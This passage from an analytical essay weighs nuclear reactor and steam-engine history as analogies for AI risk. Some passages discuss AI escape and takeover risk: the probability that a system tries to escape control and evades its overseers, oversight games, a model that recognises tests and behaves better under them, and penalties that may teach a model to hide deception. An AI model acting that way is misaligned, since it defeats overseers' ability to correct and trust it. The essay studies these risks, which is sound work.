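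The story also gives the precedent claim less support than people expect. Teller predicted a disaster by reasoning alone, and he was mistaken. Each step of his short argument was true: air contains nitrogen, hot nitrogen can fuse, fusion releases energy, and a bomb is very hot. But the argument failed because it left out the rate at which hot air loses energy. Bethe and Konopinski could calculate that rate, so they could correct him. The conceptual argument about AI that Wildeford listed also consists of a few plausible steps without any rates, and it may or may not be missing something similar. The episode does support Teller's decision to raise the question. Bethe thought the fear was nonsense but still said that Teller deserved much credit for having the question properly worked out.

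Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants AI developers to do the equivalent of that work. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed that anyone building a superintelligence should first calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of it. They named the constant after the figure in Buck's article. That figure is an odd model, because the sources give values for it that differ by a factor of nine and Bethe denied that anyone had calculated it. It is still a useful comparison as a limit on acceptable risk. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction at 3 percent, which is ten thousand times that limit.

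Computing the constant would take at least three inputs:

$$C=P(T)\times P(M\mid T)\times P(S\mid T,M).$$

$T$ means the system tries to escape control, $M$ that its overseers miss the attempt or fail to stop it in time, and $S$ that the attempt then succeeds permanently. A careful developer would add the chance that this way of dividing up the problem is wrong.

Researchers can measure something close to the second factor, at least for existing models. Tegmark's group had weaker language models oversee stronger ones in several games, including a debate and a search for backdoors hidden in code. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess and extrapolated from the results. When the overseen system was 400 points stronger than its overseers, oversight had only about an even chance of succeeding, even in the most favorable game. A forecast for superintelligence would require knowing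 how many points ahead it would be and whether results in these games carry over to a real escape attempt, and nobody knows either. It would also mean extrapolating to systems stronger than those tested, using a curve fitted to a few models, whereas Bethe extrapolated to energies lower than those he had tested, using a theory that experiments had repeatedly confirmed.

The first factor, $P(T)$, is harder still, because a weak system's good behavior is poor evidence about it. A developer can avoid the problem by setting $P(T)$ to 1, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller would have done in LA-602. The safety argument then depends entirely on the other two factors. This can work for today's models, because developers can test whether a model can get out of a particular environment and what it could do once outside. For a superintelligence, the worst plausible value of those factors is also 1 or close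 to it, and the bound becomes $C\le1$, which is true of every probability. LA-602 also used the worst values that could be justified, but those were finite areas and energies, and its authors could use physics to determine how large they could be.

A pessimist trying to prove the danger by the same method needs the lowest plausible value for each factor instead. Nobody has ruled out that $P(T)$ for a future system is close to zero, which would make the product close to zero too.

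## The first reactors and what their designers did not know

Unlike the physicists who ruled out atmospheric ignition, the people who built the first reactors could experiment on small, harmless reactors, and they learned more from these than from theory. Even so, the first large reactor stopped within a day of starting, for a reason nobody had predicted.

### Why a reactor can be steered

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons. Some of these escape, some disappear into materials that do not split, and some split further nuclei. The multiplication factor, $k$, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. Below 1 the chain reaction dies away, at exactly 1 it runs steadily, and above 1 it grows. Power follows

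$$P(t)=P(0)\,e^{(k-1)t/\ell},$$

where $\ell$ is the average time between a neutron's release and its absorption. The power therefore grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, in a time of $\ell/(k-1)$, which engineers call the reactor period.

Suppose $k$ is 1.001. Most neutrons leave the nucleus at the instant it splits, and these prompt neutrons have a lifetime of 0.001 seconds, according to training notes on nuceng.ca (2004). If all neutrons were prompt, the period would be 1 second, and the power would rise by a factor of about $10^{26}$ within a minute, which is too fast for anyone to control.

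A small share of the neutrons arrives late because some fragments of the split nucleus emit them several seconds after the split. For uranium-235, BYU's *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV* (2018) gives the delayed share as 0.64 percent and the average delay as 12.8 seconds. These neutrons raise the average lifetime to $0.001+0.0064\times12.8$, or about 0.083 seconds. The period becomes 83 seconds and the power doubles in about a minute, which gives an operator plenty of time to push in a rod.

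This calculation holds only while $k-1$ stays well below the delayed share. Once $k$ passes about 1.0064, the prompt neutrons can keep the reaction growing without the delayed ones, and the period soon falls to a second or less. Engineers call such a reactor prompt critical. Operators therefore have to stay inside a band less than one percent wide. The physical properties of uranium set that width, not the designers, and for plutonium-239 the band is about a third as wide. Physicists discovered delayed neutrons in 1939, three years before the first reactor ran.

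### Chicago Pile-1

Fermi's group built the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a squash court at the University of Chicago in the autumn of 1942. It was a pile of graphite bricks, with lumps of uranium or uranium oxide in alternate layers. Graphite slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones do.

Nobody in 1942 could have calculated $k$ from a theory of the nucleus. $k$ depends on how uranium absorbs neutrons at every speed, how many neutrons each fission releases, and traces of impurity in the graphite. In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, Fermi (1952) assumed 2.2 neutrons per fission when he estimated the pile's power. His colleagues tested each brand and lot of graphite, and they determined $k$ from measurements on small piles.

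A small pile cannot sustain a chain reaction, because too many neutrons escape through its sides. The way neutrons spread through it still reveals $k_\infty$, the multiplication factor that the same materials would have in a pile of unlimited size. The group built blocks about 2.5 meters square and 3 meters high, put neutron sources at the bottom and placed indium foils at several heights. Neutrons make indium radioactive, so the foils recorded how many neutrons had reached each height. The number fell by a factor of $e$ over a distance $b$, and

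$$k_\infty = 1+L^2\left(\frac{2\pi^2}{a^2}-\frac{1}{b^2}\right).$$

Here $a$ is the effective width of the block and $L$ measures how far neutrons travel before something absorbs them. For pile number 18, $a$ was 257 centimeters, $b$ was 62.7 centimeters and $L^2$ was about 712 square centimeters, which gives a $k_\infty$ of 1.032. If $k_\infty$ had been exactly 1, $b$ would have been 57.8 centimeters. The group's evidence that this material could sustain a chain reaction was thus a difference of five centimeters in how far neutrons climbed. Purer graphite raised $k_\infty$ to 1.039 in pile 27, and uranium metal in place of oxide raised it to 1.07 in pile 29. There were thirty of these small piles in all, according to an account published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

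The equations behind the formula treat neutrons as spreading much as heat does through metal, and disappearing at measured rates. They leave out what happens inside a nucleus, so they were only a partial model of nuclei. But they were close to a validated theory of how neutrons spread, because the group could check them in block after block.

They still took measurements on the large pile as they built it, rather than relying on the small piles to predict when it would become critical, meaning that $k$ would reach 1 after allowing for leakage. Every night during construction they left an indium foil near the center, and in the morning they measured its activity, $A$. If $k_\infty$ were exactly 1, $A$ would grow with the square of the pile's effective radius $R$, and $R^2/A$ would stay constant. With $k_\infty$ above 1, $A$ grows faster than that and would become infinite at the critical size,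 so $R^2/A$ falls to zero there. The table gives some of Fermi's readings. The last column, calculated here from his figures, gives the layer at which a straight line through that reading and the one above it reaches zero.

| Layer | Foil activity (counts per minute) | $R^2/A$ | Critical layer by straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 52 |
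| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

Fermi's own curve reached zero at about layer 56. The straight-line estimates start below that number and rise toward it, so a crew that used them would have become careful too early.

Well before layer 56, the group put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons strongly, into slots in the pile. Once a day they took the strips out to see how close the pile was to sustaining a reaction. On December 2, with 57 layers in place and the cadmium out, the reaction grew by itself. The effective $k$ was about 1.0006. Fermi gives the period as about two minutes, which roughly fits the average lifetime above, since 0.083 seconds divided by 0.0006 is about 140 seconds. With prompt neutrons alone, the period would have been under two seconds.

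Any one of the cadmium strips was enough to stop the reaction. Magnets also held two safety rods outside the pile. If the neutron intensity rose too high, the magnets released the rods and weights pulled them in, as happened on the first run at about half a watt. Fermi found it "rather easy" to hold the power steady by hand. When one of the strips was a centimeter away from its critical position, the power took about four hours to change appreciably.

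Fermi worked backward from the size at which the large pile became critical and concluded that measurements on the small piles had underestimated $k$ by 0.003 or 0.004. Smyth reports in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official history of the bomb project, that the large pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Those estimates were meant to guard against having too little uranium, which is the opposite of guarding against a runaway reaction. An error of 0.0035 is about half the range of $k$ in which people can control a reactor, and it meant that the chain reaction would start sooner than the design figures implied. The error did no harm because the group measured the large pile itself every night.

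### The shutdown at Hanford

DuPont, a chemical company, had to build reactors at Hanford in Washington State to make plutonium. Chicago Pile-1 had never run above about 200 watts. According to the US Department of Energy's *B Reactor*, the first Hanford reactor was to run at 250,000 kilowatts, while the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge in Tennessee was initially designed for 1,000 kilowatts.

The fullest account of what went wrong comes from DuPont chemist Dale Babcock, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*. John Wheeler, a physicist working with DuPont, worried that one of the many substances fission produces might absorb too many neutrons. He calculated that the reactor could tolerate a fission product with a cross section of up to about 150,000 barns. The largest cross section then known for any nucleus was about 50,000 barns, so the margin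 seemed ample.

Wheeler and Babcock went to Oak Ridge to look for signs of such a poison in the smaller reactor. They wanted to see how its reactivity, a measure of how far $k$ is from 1, changed when it started up and shut down. The operators had not calibrated their instruments for this, and the two men learned nothing. Babcock thought he had the authority to insist on a proper measurement, but he didn't insist because he did not want to make enemies. More than forty years later, he was still unsure whether he had been right. Leona Woods Marshall, a physicist at Hanford, recalls in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room* that the Oak Ridge reactor had shown some abnormal behavior that might have been caused by poisoning, though nobody could prove it.

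Operators started the Hanford reactor around midnight on September 26, 1944. Its power climbed, leveled off and began to fall. The operators pulled out control rods to compensate until none were left, and by the next evening the reactor had stopped. Crawford Greenewalt, who directed the technical work for DuPont, plotted the decline and concluded that radioactive decay must be causing it. Wheeler then identified three pairs of fission products, each a parent and its decay product, whose timing fit the decline. Three teams calculated how each pair would have changed the reactivity.

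Iodine-135 and xenon-135 matched. Fission produces the iodine, which turns into xenon over several hours, and the xenon absorbs neutrons. When the reaction stops, the xenon decays and the reactor can start again. The xenon's cross section was about 3.5 million barns, 70 times the largest then known and more than 20 times what Wheeler had thought the reactor could tolerate. Norman Hilberry, another physicist on the project, says in an interview held by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Fermi reached the same diagnosis independently at almost the same moment.

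Bankoff (2004), who took part in the work, writes in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* that the designers had predicted almost exactly how much fuel the reactor needed to become critical. He considers this a triumph, since they had taken all their measurements at or near zero power. Those measurements did not reveal the effect of xenon, which depends on power. At low power, a reactor produces little xenon, and most of it decays before it can absorb a neutron. *Calculation of xenon in a Hanford pile* (1952) reports that xenon caused larger swings in reactivity than any other source, so the designers had left out the largest source.

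A bounding argument like the one in LA-602 would not have helped them. For slow neutrons at room temperature, quantum theory allows a cross section of up to about 26 million barns per nucleus. An engineer who assumed that value for every fission product would have concluded that no reactor could run. DuPont had to decide how much spare capacity to build without a useful worst case.

### The spare channels

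The reactor recovered because it had room for more fuel. An earlier design had about 1,500 channels for uranium, but DuPont built the reactor with 2,004. As operators loaded the extra channels, the reactor overcame the xenon, and Bankoff remembers the power settling when about 1,950 were full.

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the extra tubes. Bankoff credits Hood Worthington, who led DuPont's design work and ordered a one-third margin because chemical engineers normally did. In *The Control Room*, Greenewalt asks the project's military chief for 500 more tubes after his assistant, George Graves, presses him to. Hilberry thinks Wheeler's constant worry about fission products made DuPont so conservative. Babcock recalls explaining the change to DuPont's manufacturing managers on a Saturday afternoon, just before the shield blocks were due to leave the factory. He justified it by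 listing small, mundane losses from extra instrument holes, larger safety rods, and slightly thicker aluminum. The change delayed the work by about a week. *The Manhattan Project* adds that some scientists had objected that DuPont was too cautious.

Both stories could be true, but they have different implications for AI. If Wheeler's worry led to the channels, then theory helped somewhat, because he had guessed the kind of problem but not the substance responsible. If Worthington was following company habit, then DuPont protected against a problem with no idea what it would be. The second story is more encouraging for people who must build things before they understand them.

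The channels saved the production schedule, but the reactor could probably have run without them. Babcock thought it would have run at perhaps 100 or 200 megawatts instead of 250. A Hanford veteran in *The Control Room* says it probably would not have operated at all, but Babcock's estimate is more plausible because a reactor at lower power has less xenon to overcome. DuPont's caution also went well beyond fuel channels, and much of it brought no benefit. Smyth writes that the plutonium project investigated possible causes of failure even when they were very unlikely, and that a large percentage of the results would never be used.

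Spare capacity worked at Hanford because the engineers knew which way to err. Too little reactivity would stop the reactor, but control rods could absorb an excess, and operators could leave a channel empty. At Chicago, a generous supply of uranium had been insurance against a pile that would not start, but it also made a runaway possible, so Fermi's group combined it with cadmium and nightly measurements. Engineers cannot use more of something as a safety margin if they don't know whether it makes the system safer.

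The failure at Hanford was harmless because the xenon absorbed neutrons and shut the reactor down, which gave everyone time to think. Hanford is therefore a good example of people finishing a project despite an incomplete model, but not of people avoiding a catastrophe.

### Chernobyl

The surprise at Chernobyl in 1986 had the opposite sign. By then physicists had been running reactors for more than forty years, and they understood the physics behind the accident. The main source on the accident is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, in which advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised their own 1986 report.

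The Chernobyl reactor used graphite to slow its neutrons and boiling water to carry away heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When more of it turned to steam, it absorbed fewer, so $k$ and power rose and more water boiled. Engineers call the size and sign of this effect the void coefficient. The design documents gave it as negative, meaning that steam would reduce $k$, which was true for fresh fuel. Calculations after the accident showed that with the fuel partly used, as it usually was, losing all the cooling water would raise reactivity by four to five times the delayed share of neutrons. A reactor becomes prompt critical when its reactivity exceeds that share.

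The emergency rods also had a defect. Each had a length of graphite below its neutron-absorbing section. When a rod was fully out, there was 1.25 meters of water beneath the graphite, and as the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. An emergency shutdown therefore began by raising reactivity there. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully, whereas Babcock remembered a limit of two or three seconds for the safety rods at Hanford. The computer that calculated how much absorbing material was left in the core was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes each time. At low power, with the detectors inside the core switched off, operators had to control the reactor largely by experience and intuition.

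On April 26 the Chernobyl operators were running a test on the turbogenerator at low power. Xenon, which had stopped the Hanford reactor, had built up unevenly in the core, and they had withdrawn most of the rods to compensate. The pumps slowed, less coolant flowed, and power rose uncontrollably within seconds. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, puts the peak at between 140 and 400 times full power. It also describes two rival explanations of what triggered the surge. One is that boiling spread upward from the bottom of the core, and the other is that the graphite on the descending rods set it off. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who oversaw the test and later went to prison for it, rejected the boiling explanation in the same magazine. He had an obvious interest in blaming the rods. But specialists with a full set of equations could still disagree years later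 about what had started the accident, because the result was so sensitive to details that nobody had recorded well.

Engineers knew about both defects before the accident. The Los Angeles Times article *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported in August 1986 that nuclear engineers knew the void effect well. Some analysts suspected that Soviet designers had knowingly accepted less safety in return for cheaper fuel. Engineers had found the problem with the rods in 1983, during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but nobody had made them by 1986, and the precautions he recommended did not get into the operating instructions. The foreword to INSAG-7 lists unclear lines of responsibility and poor communication among designers, manufacturers, operators and regulators as critical factors. It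 also says that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania.

Soviet officials first blamed the operators for the Chernobyl disaster. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Valery Legasov, the scientist who presented their case in Vienna in 1986, argued that only flagrant violations of the rules could have caused it. The IAEA's advisers have since admitted that they found this explanation plausible and did not try to work out alternatives.

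Someone making the warning claim can fairly point out that a field with tested equations built a reactor at Chernobyl whose control rods could briefly increase its power. But an engineer who had the right void coefficient and knew about the rods could have used existing theory to predict the danger. Engineers used the same physics for Western reactors in which losing water lowers $k$. The accident is better evidence that institutions matter than that people cannot control reactors.

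But institutions need something to pass on. One engineer can send another a reactor's void coefficient, and the second can tell from its sign that the reactor is dangerous. A well-run AI company can circulate test results just as promptly, but its staff may not agree about which results are alarming. Good communication is probably worth having with or without a theory. Chernobyl suggests that alignment would need good communication even if it had a theory, but gives no reason to think communication could replace one.

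In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares stress another difference, which is that when a nuclear plant explodes, people elsewhere can learn from it and do better. Engineers did modify the remaining Chernobyl-type reactors, including their control rods. But people can also fail to learn from an accident they survive, as Three Mile Island shows.

### What would count as a small pile for AI

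Chicago Pile-1 is a good example for people who say that engineers work from partial models. Fermi's group could not calculate $k$ from theory, and they built a reactor anyway. Critics of the analogy can reply that the group did not need to calculate $k$, because they could measure it in piles too small for a runaway reaction. The critics' argument is stronger, because neutron leakage kept the small piles safe however the uranium behaved, and the group knew how to correct for that leakage when measuring $k$.

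One possible AI counterpart is a small model that developers train in the same way as a large one. From a series of small training runs, developers can predict fairly well how accurately a much larger model will predict text, but they cannot tell from that accuracy whether the larger model will resist correction. A small pile contained the same graphite and uranium as the large one, whereas a small model may behave well only because it is too weak to do otherwise.

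Developers can also test the full-sized model in an isolated environment, and they already base safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) on such tests. But the test conditions differ from those of real use. Graphite absorbs neutrons at the same rate whether or not a physicist has put a foil in it, whereas a capable model might recognize a test and behave better than it would with real opportunities to do harm. The oversight games that Tegmark's group ran come closest to Fermi's method, though the group had no tested equations to support its extrapolation.

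Hanford is also awkward for the critics, because small tests did not predict everything about the full-sized reactor. Tests at nearly zero power correctly showed how much fuel it would need to go critical, but the expectation that it would keep running proved wrong. A smaller reactor with some xenon in it was available for study at Oak Ridge, and Wheeler and Babcock had even gone there to look for a poison. A small system reveals an effect only if the effect is large enough to notice and someone has set up instruments to detect it. The surprise at Hanford was mild and the engineers fixed it, as an optimist about AI may point out, but that depended on xenon slowing the reaction. At Chernobyl, steam sped up the reaction and left the operators only seconds to respond.

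Some AI safety measures have an obvious safe direction even without a theory. A model without internet access can do less damage than the same model with it, much as a reactor with more cadmium in it is further from a runaway reaction. For other measures, the safe direction is unclear. If developers penalize a model whenever they catch it deceiving them, it might become more honest or better at avoiding detection, and penalizing it more adds a safety margin only if it becomes more honest.

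Fermi's group built their reactor one layer at a time, and Barnett and colleagues and Collier expect AI developers to proceed gradually too. But Fermi's group knew before they started that $R^2/A$ would reach zero at the critical size, so they could estimate from each night's reading how many layers they had left. AI developers can plot dozens of measurements against the size of a model, but nobody yet knows at what point on any of those plots people could lose control.

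## Steam power, which was engineered before it was understood

Reactor designers began with measured properties of neutrons, but steam engineers built engines for more than a century without a theory of how they worked. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water out of a mine by 1712. In 1769 James Watt patented the separate condenser, which saved much of the fuel that Newcomen's engine wasted (Yamamoto, *Historical Development in the Thought of Thermal Science*). The French engineer Sadi Carnot, who complained that people were still improving engines more or less by chance, published the first general theory of heat engines in 1824. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) stated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850.

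Early steam engineers did have partial models. For a patent of 1782, Watt calculated what would happen if he shut off the steam after a quarter of the piston's stroke and let it expand. Using the rule that a gas loses pressure as its volume grows, he found that the average pressure would be 58% of the full pressure, so a quarter of the steam would do more than half the work of a full cylinder. He ignored the cooling of the steam as it expanded, which Carnot later pointed out, but his answer was accurate enough to be useful.

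### Carnot's maximum

Carnot wanted to know whether there was a limit to the work an engine could get from a given amount of heat, and whether some other substance might do better than steam. Like most of his contemporaries, he believed heat was a fluid, called caloric, that could not be created or destroyed. He thought caloric did work as it flowed from a hot body to a cold one, much as falling water turns a mill wheel, and that all of it reached the cold body.

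Carnot's ideal engine is a gas in a cylinder with a piston. The gas expands while it touches the hot body and takes in heat. It then expands further, touching neither body, until it cools to the temperature of the cold body. The piston compresses the gas while it touches the cold body and gives up heat, then compresses it further, again touching neither body, until it returns to the temperature of the hot body. Heat never passes directly between things at different temperatures, so no temperature difference that could produce work is wasted. The cycle can also run backward, using work to move heat from the cold body to the hot one.

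Now suppose an engine could get more work than the ideal engine from the same heat. It could drive the ideal engine backward, which would return all the heat to the hot body and leave some work over. Repeating this would give unlimited work from nothing. Carnot considered that impossible, partly because every attempt at a perpetual-motion machine had failed. So no engine can get more work from the same heat than a reversible one operating between the same two temperatures, and this maximum does not depend on the working substance.

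In modern form, the largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

$$\eta_{\max}=1-\frac{T_c}{T_h},$$

where $T_h$ and $T_c$ are the temperatures of the hot and cold bodies, measured from absolute zero. Carnot's typical engine had steam at 160°C and a condenser at 40°C, or 433 and 313 kelvins. That gives $1-313/433$, or about 28 percent, however well anyone makes the piston.

### What the false premise damaged

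In the 1840s James Joule showed that friction generates heat, so caloric is not conserved. An engine turns part of its heat into work, so less heat reaches the cold body. Carnot's proof then fails as he wrote it. If a better engine drives the ideal one backward, the leftover work no longer comes from nothing, because the cold body has lost exactly that much heat. To save the conclusion, Clausius and Thomson had to add a new principle, the second law of thermodynamics. In one version, no engine can keep turning heat from a single body into work with no other effect.

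Carnot's conclusion survived because his proof relied little on caloric. He used caloric to track the heat, but the main steps were the reversible cycle and the impossibility of getting work from nothing. Where he relied on caloric more heavily, he went wrong. He calculated from the conservation of caloric and some poor measurements that the heat capacity of air at 1,024 atmospheres would be about a sixth of its value at one atmosphere. In later theory, the heat capacity of an ideal gas does not depend on pressure.

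Carnot's assumption that an engine uses up no heat also led to errors in his numbers. For steam falling one degree from 100°C, his figures convert to an efficiency of 0.26 percent, very close to the modern 0.27. But a long fall is a series of short ones, and if all the heat survives each step, the efficiencies add up to $\ln(T_h/T_c)$ instead of $1-T_c/T_h$. That gives 32 percent instead of 28 for the engine above, and 154 percent instead of 79 for a fire at 1,000°C with surroundings at 0°C. Carnot suspected that the yield fell off at high temperatures and halved his estimate of what coal could do. Even so, his maximum for a kilogram of coal, which he called very rough, comes to about 31 percent more energy than the coal's heat contains.

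Carnot is still the best historical support for reasoning from disputed abstractions. He found a limit on every possible heat engine by thinking about an engine nobody could build, while relying on the false theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. People who liken expected-utility theory to thermodynamics are hoping for a similar result, but they may lack two advantages Carnot had. His proof relied mainly on the premise that perpetual motion is impossible, which was supported by a long record of failed machines. He could also measure his quantities, since thermometers and calorimeters gave usable readings whether or not caloric existed. He checked his claim that the limit is the same for every working substance by comparing air with steam near freezing, and got 1.395 and 1.290 in his units of work. Alcohol and steam, compared near 78°C, gave 1.230 and 1.212.

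Carnot was also lucky. In private notes published long after his death, he came to suspect that heat was a form of motion, but then could not explain why an engine needed a cold body. The second law of thermodynamics later supplied the explanation, though he had no way of knowing that anything would.

A theorist who cites Carnot should therefore be able to say which premise the argument depends on and what supports it apart from the disputed idea. In the six-line argument for AI danger, "goal" or something like it appears in most of the steps, so the argument depends on that idea far more than Carnot's proof depended on caloric. The conclusions also differ in kind. Carnot proved that no engine could exceed a certain limit, but his theory didn't describe how a particular engine would behave, and the best pumping engines of his day reached about a twelfth of the true limit.

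### Bursting boilers

Carnot's theory did not predict when a boiler would burst, but it gave engineers a reason to use hotter steam, which in practice meant higher pressure. Carnot knew that boilers often exploded and was confident that somebody would find a way to prevent it. So the theory helped people build more powerful engines before it helped them build safe ones. In his 2023 essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares similarly argues that a real science of AI would probably make systems more powerful well before it let anyone align them.

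American steamboats have the best-documented record of such accidents. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, cite an estimate of 3,270 people killed across the country between 1816 and 1848. For the western rivers they give yearly rates and traffic, from which the totals below are calculated. (The traffic printed for 1830 repeats that of 1828, so the first row uses the figure that the rates imply.)

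| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1829–1836 | 54 | 505 | 0.24 |
| 1837–1844 | 74 | 777 | 0.13 |
| 1845–1852 | 103 | 1,191 | 0.10 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 0.03 |

Steamboats got steadily safer per mile, but total deaths rose because traffic grew faster than safety improved. Boilermakers, captains and engineers made most of the early improvement through small changes in machinery and practice. By the 1850s, the risk per mile of dying in an explosion was lower than the risk of dying in a car in the 1920s, though the two measures are not quite comparable.

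People on the rivers knew that boilers tended to explode when the water in them was low, but not why. One popular theory held that the water broke up into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbor and killed 13 people, and Congress considered banning high-pressure boilers. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, Congress had virtually no information about boilers, and the resolution died. That may have been for the best, since by 1832 low-pressure boilers had injured more people than high-pressure ones, as Langlois and colleagues note.

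In 1830 an explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to investigate. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache ran experiments, including blowing up boilers in a quarry. They showed that water does not turn into explosive hydrogen inside a boiler and that a boiler can burst without a sudden rise in pressure. They also found that injecting water into very hot, dry steam lowered the pressure, and that more water lowered it further, though many people believed that the injected water flashed into vapor and burst the boiler.

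The real danger of low water was that it left iron exposed to the fire, and hot iron is weak. Boats kept their fires going at the dock, but their pumps ran off the main shaft, so they stopped supplying water when the boat stopped. Most explosions happened at or near docks. In the years just before 1852, many boats adopted a separate pump that fixed this. The Institute's report might have helped sooner, but outside the Institute's journal, only 500 copies were printed. The Patent Office included long extracts in an 1849 report, which had a print run of 10,000.

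Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law required inspections twice a year but did not specify what inspectors should look for, and an inspector's only income was the five-dollar fee paid by the boat's owner. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) lists the obstacles Congress faced: owners' opposition, disagreement about causes, and doubts about its own power to interfere with private property. A stronger law in 1852 capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch and required inspectors to test every boiler each year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. It also required a locked safety valve and an adequate water supply, and let inspectors license engineers.

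Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect of the 1838 law but a clear effect of the 1852 law. They estimate that without the 1852 law, there would have been about four times as many explosions per mile in 1853, but less than twice as many in 1860. They suspect that government research improved safety more than government rules did, but this is hard to prove because the 1852 law drew on that research.

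The water test needed very little theory. In a cylinder of radius $r$ and wall thickness $t$ under pressure $p$, the stress in the metal is $pr/t$. A typical river boiler was 42 inches across with quarter-inch walls, so at its working pressure of 110 pounds the stress was about 9,200 pounds per square inch. The test raised the pressure to one and a half times that level, and the stress to about 13,900. Water barely compresses and stores little energy, so a boiler that failed the test would usually crack and leak, and inspectors could survive the failure. The test depended on knowing that pressure was what mattered, and nobody can yet name the quantity that AI developers should raise in a similar test.

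Boilers kept exploding after the theory of thermodynamics was established. An insurer counted 365 explosions in the United States in 1897, nearly fifty years after Clausius and Thomson set out the theory. Massachusetts adopted detailed rules for building boilers in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national model code in 1915. Accidents alone had not been enough to produce such rules. Scientific American complained in *Steam Boilers in Cities* that New York had taken no preventive measures even after a terrible explosion there.

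### Early aviation

Critics of conceptual arguments say the history of steam shows that useful theory comes out of working machines, and that people who want a theory of AI should therefore study existing AI systems. Soares thinks the field has lost something as it developed. He writes that AI "used to be a science", because early researchers were trying to work out how thinking works, whereas engineers now build enormous networks and train them on enormous amounts of data.

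One commenter answered that this was like saying aerodynamics was a science until people started building planes. Another brought up the Wright brothers. Some alignment researchers like a version of their story in which rivals put engines on aircraft they could not steer, and the Wrights succeeded because they solved control first. The commenter thinks the Wrights instead solved control by building gliders that flew well enough for control problems to appear. The brothers followed the published data until their gliders disappointed them. In the winter of 1901 they built a wind tunnel and tested more than two hundred wing shapes. Their 1902 glider turned badly until they added a movable rudder, and by the end of that year they had made over a thousand glides.

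That seems right, but the Wrights also finished the controls before they added an engine. They could work in that order because mistakes in a glider a few feet above sand were unlikely to do serious harm. Gliding still wasn't perfectly safe. Otto Lilienthal, the most famous glider pilot before them, died in a crash in 1896, and others continued his work.

A defender of Soares objected that the Wrights understood flight much better than anyone understands language models, and compared machine learning to ancient cooking and medicine. The comparison is less damning than it sounds, because ancient cooks fed people well enough. The difference in measurement is more serious. A wind tunnel measured lift and drag, the quantities the Wrights needed in order to fly, and AI researchers don't yet have a counterpart to those quantities.

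### Failures that leave time for another try

AI researcher Chris Olah drew a chart of how hard alignment might be, with "steam engine" toward the easy end. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, has said that alignment is in that easy region if developers only need to train away faults that are easy to detect, and that he expects them to succeed in that case.

A forum essay disputes this. Its author asks the reader to imagine being told in 1765 to build a steam-powered vehicle, on pain of death if it goes wrong. Earlier steam engines were mostly pumps, which need no brakes. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot finished a steam vehicle in 1769 after four years of work, and is said to have driven it into a wall because it had no brakes. The author argues that developers might likewise fix every fault in one AI, then find that their methods fail on a more capable successor, which escapes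 before they can do the little extra tinkering that could have solved the problem.

Cugnot is a slightly weak example, since wagon drivers already used drag shoes to slow their wheels on hills and might have warned him. But the steamboat figures support the general point. On the western rivers, 231 explosions occurred from 1829 to 1852, before an effective law was in force. If each had carried a 1 percent chance of ending humanity (an invented figure), the chance of surviving all of them would have been $0.99^{231}$, or about 10 percent. People can learn from that many failures only if nearly every one is survivable.

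The same figures also show how much of the delay was avoidable. The Franklin Institute finished its experiments in 1836, after 54 of those explosions, and on the same assumption the chance of surviving 54 is 58 percent. Most of the remaining risk came from the next sixteen years, when the knowledge existed but few people used it. Developers who believed that failure could be final might act on such findings faster than steamboat owners did, though the owners also had reason to act, since they were losing their own boats.

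The essay stipulates that the driver dies, so the case for a single attempt needs separate support. Soares gives two analogies. The first is Newtonian mechanics, which made very accurate predictions for centuries but would still ruin a mission to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. The only early warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. In the second, you are thinking of making a man called Bob dictator. You could first make him mock dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople could still throw him out, so his good behavior would tell you little about what he would do with an army.

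The Newton example is a weaker argument than the Bob example because its error grows gradually. Newton's formula for momentum is too low by a fraction of roughly $v^2/2c^2$ at moderate speeds, where $v$ is the ship's speed and $c$ the speed of light. That is 0.005 percent at a hundredth of light speed and 0.5 percent at a tenth. Engineers who built faster ships year by year would see the error growing long before it made a mission fail. Bob's situation changes abruptly. Once he commands the army, he has an option he never had before, and his behavior as mock dictator need not have changed gradually beforehand. *AI safety seems hard to measure* makes a similar point by comparing research on weaker AI to testing human medicine only on mice, and the arrival of far more capable AI to first contact with aliens.

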